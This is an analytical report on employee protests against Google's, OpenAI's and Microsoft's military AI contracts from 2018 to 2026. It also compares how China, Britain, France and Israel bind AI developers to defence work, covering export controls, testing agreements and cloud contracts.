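Google had an 18-month contract for Project Maven, then a pilot for analysing drone footage. When staff found out, they wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". By early April 2018 the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, according to the New York Times, equal to roughly 3.6% of the about 85,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Several people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published the AI principles that ruled out weapons.

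The protest changed Google's conduct, but it did not stop Maven. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Both companies also kept bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract despite objections from some of their staff, according to *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (Axios, 2020). Microsoft won that contract in 2019. So even in 2018, when Google's employees succeeded, technology workers could not generally veto military sales.

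After its withdrawal, Google set up a division for government customers and returned to Pentagon work, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025).

### The letters and resignations of 2026

The next large protest began with the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. On 26 February 2026 more than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). A public petition, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked Google and OpenAI not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. A coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft published a similar letter on 27 February, according to Bloomberg Government's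 *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

In April, as Google was about to sign its classified agreement, staff sent Pichai another letter. They went further than the February petition and asked Google to refuse all classified work, arguing that employees could never find out about harmful uses on a secret network. The signers included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

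| Date | Letter | Signers | Share of Google's workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2018 | Against Project Maven | More than 3,100 at Google | 3.6% |
| 27 February 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided" | 176 from Google, 47 from OpenAI | 0.09% |
| 28 February 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided" | 573 from Google, 93 from OpenAI | 0.3% |
| 10 March 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Nearly 900 at both firms | Below 0.5% |
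| April 2026 | Against classified work | More than 560 at Google | 0.3% |
| 4 May 2026 | Against classified work | About 1,000 at Google | 0.5% |

The count for 27 February comes from Lee (2026) and may include former staff. The next day's figures come from *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) and cover current employees only. The last count is one DeepMind researcher's estimate. Lee puts Google's workforce at about 187,000 in mid-2025. At that size, a letter at Google would need about 6,800 signatures to match the share who signed in 2018.

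OpenAI's staff signed at a higher rate. The company employed several thousand people, and its 93 signers would be 2.3% of a workforce of 4,000 or 1.2% of a workforce of 8,000.

We cannot assume that staff who did not sign support the contracts, just as CSET can infer little about the people who ignored its email. Some Google staff had not even heard of the April letter. A company-wide count also includes sales staff and lawyers, and managers may worry more about signatures from a few hundred researchers who build the models than about thousands from elsewhere in the company.

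In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. This argument was more cautious than the petition's, and employees who favoured defence work could also accept it.

Some workers left. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon agreement. She said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". A Google director resigned in June over the company's Pentagon contracts, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist, left DeepMind after lobbying Dean in person and drafting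 limits for government contracts. He says Google never evaluated those limits. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, he also says that senior managers had insisted the company would not give in.

In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from DeepMind because of Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who have quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Liguori had joined to work on making electricity grids more efficient. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to.

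None of this ended an agreement. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, and it was one of the eight firms in the Pentagon's 1 May announcement.

### Why did Google give way once and not again?

Current and former staff gave several explanations in interviews with Nolan (2026) for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. All of the interviewees are critics of the agreement, and Google did not comment.

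Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, points to layoffs. People who fear for their jobs are less likely to annoy their employer, and companies that hope to replace engineers with AI have less reason to listen. If this is right, the most secure staff should protest the most. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), and its researchers have indeed been prominent in the protests. Layoffs may therefore help explain why so few people signed elsewhere in Google, but they do not explain why Google rejected requests from researchers it was eager to keep.

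Laura Nolan also says that Google learned from 2018 and closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The February petition is evidence that staff can organise without them, since its signatures roughly tripled in a day on a public website. But the Anthropic dispute was in the headlines at the time. Google signed its own agreement quietly, and the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune said that many colleagues did not know about it. Internal forums probably matter most when a company doesn't announce what it is doing.

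Competition from other suppliers explains less than it seems to about why Google made its agreement in 2026, because Amazon and Microsoft were also willing to take its place in 2018, when it withdrew. By 2026, however, OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted "any lawful use" terms, so Google could describe its own agreement as normal. Refusing would have put it in the same position as Anthropic.

That position had become dangerous by April 2026, when Google signed, because the Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In 2018 Google had risked losing a contract and some goodwill in Washington. Now it could reasonably tell its staff that it might be declared a risk too, which would have harmed it far more than a few resignations. Legal pressure can help explain why Google accepted such loose terms, but not why it had gone back to defence work, because it had dropped its pledge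 on weapons in February 2025 and supplied Gemini to GenAI.mil that December, before Hegseth threatened anyone.

Opinion among staff may also have shifted towards the military, though no one has asked AI workers the same survey question twice. Most of CSET's respondents were already neutral or positive in 2020, less than two years after the Maven protest, so the protesters may have been a minority even then. The public remained wary of military AI. Morning Consult's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults in which 79% said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans.

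The product had also changed. Maven was a separate project with its own contract, so Google could drop it without affecting anything else. The 2026 agreement covers Gemini, Google's main AI model. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading photographs for ordinary customers may also be making it better for the Pentagon, and cannot avoid this by transferring to another part of the Gemini team. Even in 2020, only 17% of CSET's respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects.

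Two episodes are too few to separate the effects of so many causes. The timing suggests that Google's leaders had decided to return to defence well before the protest began, and that the treatment of Anthropic then made it risky to insist on stricter terms. Layoffs and closed forums probably kept the protest smaller, but 6,800 signatures would probably not have been enough to change the decision.

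### What staff have gained

Employees have had more success changing the terms of defence work than stopping it. After OpenAI's agreement of 27 February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and the company strengthened the wording on surveillance. Staff had objected, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, and nobody outside the company can say which mattered more.

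Liguori's resignation may have prompted DeepMind to reconsider its limits on what researchers can say. She published the company's employment agreement for researchers, which bans them for life from criticising it. According to Steinhorn, whose newsletter favours the union drive at DeepMind, the company is now considering amending the clause for existing staff. If it does, those who leave will be freer to describe what they objected to.

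In CSET's survey, 46% of respondents thought their input mattered to their company's decisions about funding, while 35% disagreed. An employee's influence depends on how hard they are to replace. Someone who quits over defence work loses their salary and changes little if the company can replace them in a month. A specialist who would take a year to replace can delay a product by leaving, but then has no say in what the company does next.

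A union would let staff press their case without resigning. On 12 November 2026 two British unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support at Google DeepMind for a ballot on recognition. About 1,000 people in product-focused roles would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED. Earlier talks on voluntary recognition had failed. A union official said management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

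Steinhorn reports that by 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon, and puts the number of staff covered at 1,200. The organisers hope more than half will take part. If just over half do, a little over 300 votes in favour would win. No ruling on the application was public in early December.

The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that lets armed forces automate killing. DeepMind's lawyers say that a recognised union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. They are partly right. When the committee orders recognition, British law requires the employer to bargain only on pay, hours and holidays, though DeepMind could agree to discuss more. British law also protects strikes only when they are mainly about employment matters, so a strike for a right to refuse certain tasks is more likely to be protected than a strike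 to cancel a contract.

American technology workers start from a weaker position. Only 3.7% of US workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of all US workers.

Liguori argues that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need constant maintenance. That is probably true of a commercial service that competes with a new rival every few weeks, but a strike would affect the Pentagon more slowly. A model already installed on a classified network can keep running without its developer, as Claude did, so the armed forces would mainly lose the next version. If they use a model through the company's own cloud, a strike could interrupt their work much sooner. The rule in NSPM-11 against disabling a system in use would give the company a strong reason to keep enough staff at work to prevent such an interruption.

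## How do other countries tie AI firms to defence?

Anthropic and the Pentagon are at least subject to the same courts and Congress. Britain, France and Israel use many models and cloud services from American companies, which answer first to the US government. China has strong developers of its own, and its laws give the state far more power over them.

| | China | Britain | France | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
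| Who builds the models | Private Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | Mostly American firms, including London-based Google DeepMind | Mistral, alongside American firms | Mostly American firms |
| How the state reaches the firms | Contracts, legal duties and export rules | Voluntary testing agreements and contracts | A framework agreement with Mistral | Cloud contracts and military service |
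| What firms may refuse | Very little, in law | Testing, sales and uses their contracts exclude | Sales, except under emergency powers | Uses their terms forbid, unless the contract overrides them |
| What staff face | Travel approval and exit bans | Vetting for secret work | Vetting and strict secrecy law | Conscription and reserve duty, or dismissal for some protests |

### China

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of using civilian companies and universities to strengthen the armed forces, partly by opening military contracts to them. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, but their aims have not changed.

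In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, examined who wins AI-related contracts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They collected 2,857 award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and classified the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

| Supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
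|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with no declared state owner | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned firms | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The figure of 410 is estimated from the average value and the share of notices without a price. On that basis, firms with no declared state owner won about 48% of the contracts but 26% of the disclosed money. State-owned firms received 63% of the disclosed money, more than half of it through their own research institutes.

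Many new suppliers have therefore won contracts under the policy, mostly for small jobs. The newcomers won 61% of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63% for the state firms. This suggests some real competition, but each notice lists only the three strongest bidders, so the count may miss many newcomers that lost. The study also has no figures from before 2023, and McFaul and colleagues do not claim that the policy caused the pattern.

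The researchers relied on companies' descriptions of themselves, so the label makes some of the newcomers sound more independent than they are. Sichuan Tengden, for example, sold the PLA a complete combat drone, which private firms had hardly ever done. But its founder was a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company.

The notices also leave out classified purchases. The notices that list prices add up to $535.5 million, a tiny part of Chinese military spending over two years.

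The suppliers in the study mostly sell drones, simulators, and software for speech or satellite data, so the study offers little information about frontier models. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines the PLA's requests from the same two years, which included software to support commanders' decisions, combine data and improve sensors.

The PLA may not need a contract to get a frontier model. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, which military engineers can download without asking. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with PLA links had downloaded an American model, Meta's Llama, and used it to build an intelligence tool called ChatBIT, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

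Chinese firms have little legal room to refuse a direct request. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. No leading Chinese AI firm is known to have publicly refused the PLA, though some may have resisted in private.

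China also restricts where AI staff can travel. Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that leading specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel since early 2026. In September, officials began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Other outlets relayed the report, including InternetUA in *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). 吳 (2026) notes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* that nuclear scientists and heads of state firms already faced such controls, and that the new ones are not a complete travel ban.

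Under formal, public rules in force since 15 September 2026, China's government can stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials could easily stretch such vague terms. The controls may also backfire by giving ambitious engineers a reason to emigrate before they become important enough to need permission.

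On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), gave the public until 15 November to comment. Until the final list takes effect, firms must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it abroad or come under foreign control.

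The draft has two levels:

- **Banned:** AI that writes and alters malicious code, and core technology for models trained on the most sensitive national data or for agents that serve national defence.
- **Restricted:** other listed technologies, including AI that helps find software flaws, which firms could export with a licence.

*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, describes the rules on sensitive data and defence agents. The other examples come from *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. According to the Xinhua report, a firm would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use the model through an app or an API. The controls therefore apply mainly when the model itself leaves China.

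Publishing model weights would still be easy, since the ministry promises nearly automatic licences for open-source releases and exempts technology that is already public. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Firms appear to have had some influence on the draft. In July the Trivium China Podcast discussed reported talks between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. In October the ministry said it had listened to the main companies before publishing the list (iFeng, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

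### Britain

Britain has excellent AI researchers but no British-owned firm among the leading developers. DeepMind is based in London, but Google bought it in 2014. Its founders reportedly obtained a promise at the time that the military would not use its technology. British ministers gained the power to block takeovers of AI firms on security grounds in 2022, eight years after the sale.

The British government gets access to unreleased models mainly through the AI Security Institute. The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025, when ministers told it to concentrate on crime and national security. It is part of the science ministry but works with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and the intelligence services.

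The institute tests models under voluntary agreements, much as CAISI does in the United States. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given the institute access to their models before release, although they had supported the idea at a summit five months earlier. But by the end of that year the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

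The institute gets access partly because its work is useful to the firms. In 2025 OpenAI gave the institute's testers a version of a model without the usual refusals and let them see how unreleased safeguards worked. The testers submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse. A government can therefore learn a good deal about foreign models without a large budget or a law to compel testing. But the developer can withdraw access at any time, and the agreements do not let the armed forces use a model.

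The armed forces get their technology through ordinary contracts, also largely with American firms. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for secure computing in Britain. Within days it also announced a partnership with Palantir. The ministry would look for work worth up to £750 million over five years, and Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country. At the end of the year the ministry awarded Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition.

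Keeping the computers in Britain protects the data better than sending it abroad, and a system with no outside connection is hard for its maker to switch off. But the ministry still depends on the supplier for repairs and new versions. The Palantir deal could also leave the ministry, like the Pentagon, more dependent on Palantir than on any one model.

Firms in Britain can decline military work, and the state usually finds another supplier when they do. Staff need vetting to work on secret projects. The common level, Security Check, normally requires about five years' residence in Britain, and some posts are open only to British citizens. Whistleblowing law does not protect an employee who commits a crime by revealing official secrets, so someone who objects to a classified use of a model has to raise the objection through official channels or resign.

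### France

France, unlike Britain, has a national developer of general-purpose models. Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company, Mistral, in 2023. Its best models have generally trailed the leading American ones, but it publishes the weights of many of its models and lets customers run others on their own computers.

In January 2026 France's Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement it had signed with Mistral the month before. All the armed services can use Mistral's models and software, as can public bodies linked to the ministry, such as the atomic energy commission. The models run on computers under French control. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, manages the agreement and can have the models adapted using military data. The ministry did not publish the price or the conditions of use, so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral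 kept any limits like Anthropic's.

The argument for a national supplier is that a foreign supplier's government can cut off its service. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models made this argument much more credible because it did not exempt allies. A French officer who relied on either model would have lost access to it because of a decision in which France had no say.

The main argument against a national model is that it may be worse. Suppose a foreign model gives the armed forces 100 units of value a year and a national one gives 80. If the foreign supplier cuts them off, they spend six months without a model and lose 50 units. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is p, the foreign model is worth 100 − 50p on average, so the national model is better only when p is above 40%. France would be giving up a lot of value to avoid a small risk. But if a cut-off in wartime did ten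 times as much damage, the foreign model would be worth 100 − 500p, and the national model would be better once p passed 4%.

The damage depends on the task, so France does not need to use the same model for every task. It could use the best foreign model for routine paperwork and keep Mistral for work that must continue during a dispute with the US government.

Mistral is also not wholly French. American investors own part of it, its largest outside shareholder is the Dutch company ASML, and it trains its models on American chips. AMIAD's classified supercomputer came from the French company Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. These ties are less dangerous than relying on a foreign cloud service, since a chip keeps working after its maker stops dealing with the customer, but France could still have trouble buying the next generation of chips.

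A national supplier also has less freedom than a foreign one. France can review foreign purchases of AI firms, and a 2023 law widened its power to requisition companies, goods and services when the nation is under threat. The government has not used this power on Mistral and has had no publicly known reason to. Staff on classified projects need a clearance, and France's whistleblower law excludes defence secrets, so an engineer who discovered a troubling use could not lawfully tell a newspaper about it.

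### Israel

Israel has a large technology industry but no developer at the level of OpenAI or Anthropic. The most unusual link between its firms and its armed forces is the people who work for both. Most Jewish Israelis serve as conscripts, and the military selects some of the most technically gifted for Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. These recruits leave in their early twenties with several years' experience with large data systems. Many then start or join technology firms, and the military can call them back as reservists.

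After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Israeli military drew on reservists from technology firms on a large scale. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had built its own language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations. Reservists who worked at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft provided expertise that the unit lacked. This required no contract with their employers, and company usage policies do not cover the knowledge that engineers bring with them.

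The same movement of people can give firms military knowledge. A former intelligence officer knows what the armed forces need and whom to call, so a new company can find its first customer more easily than a comparable one in California. This movement also makes it hard for an Israeli engineer to keep a civilian career separate from military work. In a public letter in 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200 refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians, and the military later discharged them from the reserves.

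The armed forces have relied heavily on American cloud companies for computing power. In August 2025 the same three publications reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. Microsoft had said in May that a review found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

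Events then moved quickly:

1. On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review by an outside law firm.
2. On 26 August protesters, including current and former employees, occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft dismissed several of the employees involved.
3. On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry.

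The review relied on Microsoft's own business records rather than the military's files. Those records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and which AI services it had bought. Smith said the company did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, in Israel or anywhere else.

Employees had protested for more than a year before the August report, and Microsoft acted within two months of it. The reporting therefore probably mattered more than the protest, though staff had kept attention on the issue and some may have helped the reporters. Microsoft credited the Guardian's reporting and did not reinstate the people it had dismissed.

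The decision was also narrow, because the ministry remained a customer and Microsoft continued to protect Israeli computers against cyberattacks. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, Microsoft ended its own involvement but did little to stop the surveillance.

Israel had tried to prevent this kind of refusal in Project Nimbus, a separate $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon. When Israel signed the deal in 2021, a finance ministry lawyer said the terms barred the companies from shutting down services because of a boycott. Journalists later reported, citing leaked documents, that the companies also could not deny service to particular government bodies. Google fired about 50 employees after protests against the contract in April 2024.

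### Dependence on foreign models

A country's risk from using a foreign model depends on where it runs. A foreign government can order a supplier to cut off its cloud service within minutes, while a copy on isolated military computers keeps working but slowly becomes outdated. Once a developer has published the weights, neither the developer nor its government can take them back, as ChatBIT, which was built on Llama, showed.

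China's draft export rules would leave its foreign customers in a similar position. A foreign army could use a restricted Chinese model through an API without a Chinese export licence, but it would need Beijing's approval to run a copy at home. API access would therefore be easier to get than a local copy, but also easier to cut off.

China is not wholly self-sufficient either. InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reports that in September China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. Some of those users may be Chinese officials, so the regulator had reason to worry even if the suspicion proves wrong.

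Testing agreements like Britain's help a government learn what a foreign model can do and where it is weak, but give it no way to keep the model. A national supplier like France's provides a model the government can keep, though perhaps a less capable one. A country can use both measures, and one that cannot afford its own developer could still keep a published model on its own computers as a reserve.

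### When can a supplier refuse?

Microsoft limited the Israeli military's use of its services and kept most of the business. Anthropic tried to keep limits on the US military's use of its technology, and the Pentagon excluded the company. Two cases are weak evidence, but the difference is to be expected, because Israel could take its data elsewhere but could not order American agencies to stop buying from Microsoft or threaten the company's main market. A supplier therefore has more freedom with foreign governments than with its own, which can use orders, investigations and emergency laws against it.

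This weakens one hope people may place in national suppliers. A French firm may share French values, but it would probably find it harder to refuse the French army than an American firm would. Refusal would be even riskier in China, where firms are legally expected to cooperate and officials control whether staff can travel.

A firm also has to know about a use before it can refuse it. Microsoft could check its own storage records, but Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do on a classified network. As more governments move models onto isolated computers to protect themselves from foreign suppliers, those suppliers will find it harder to notice misuse. A firm's best chance to insist on a limit is before it signs. After that, it may not learn of a breach, and a customer that expected a refusal may have ruled it out in the contract, as in the Nimbus terms.
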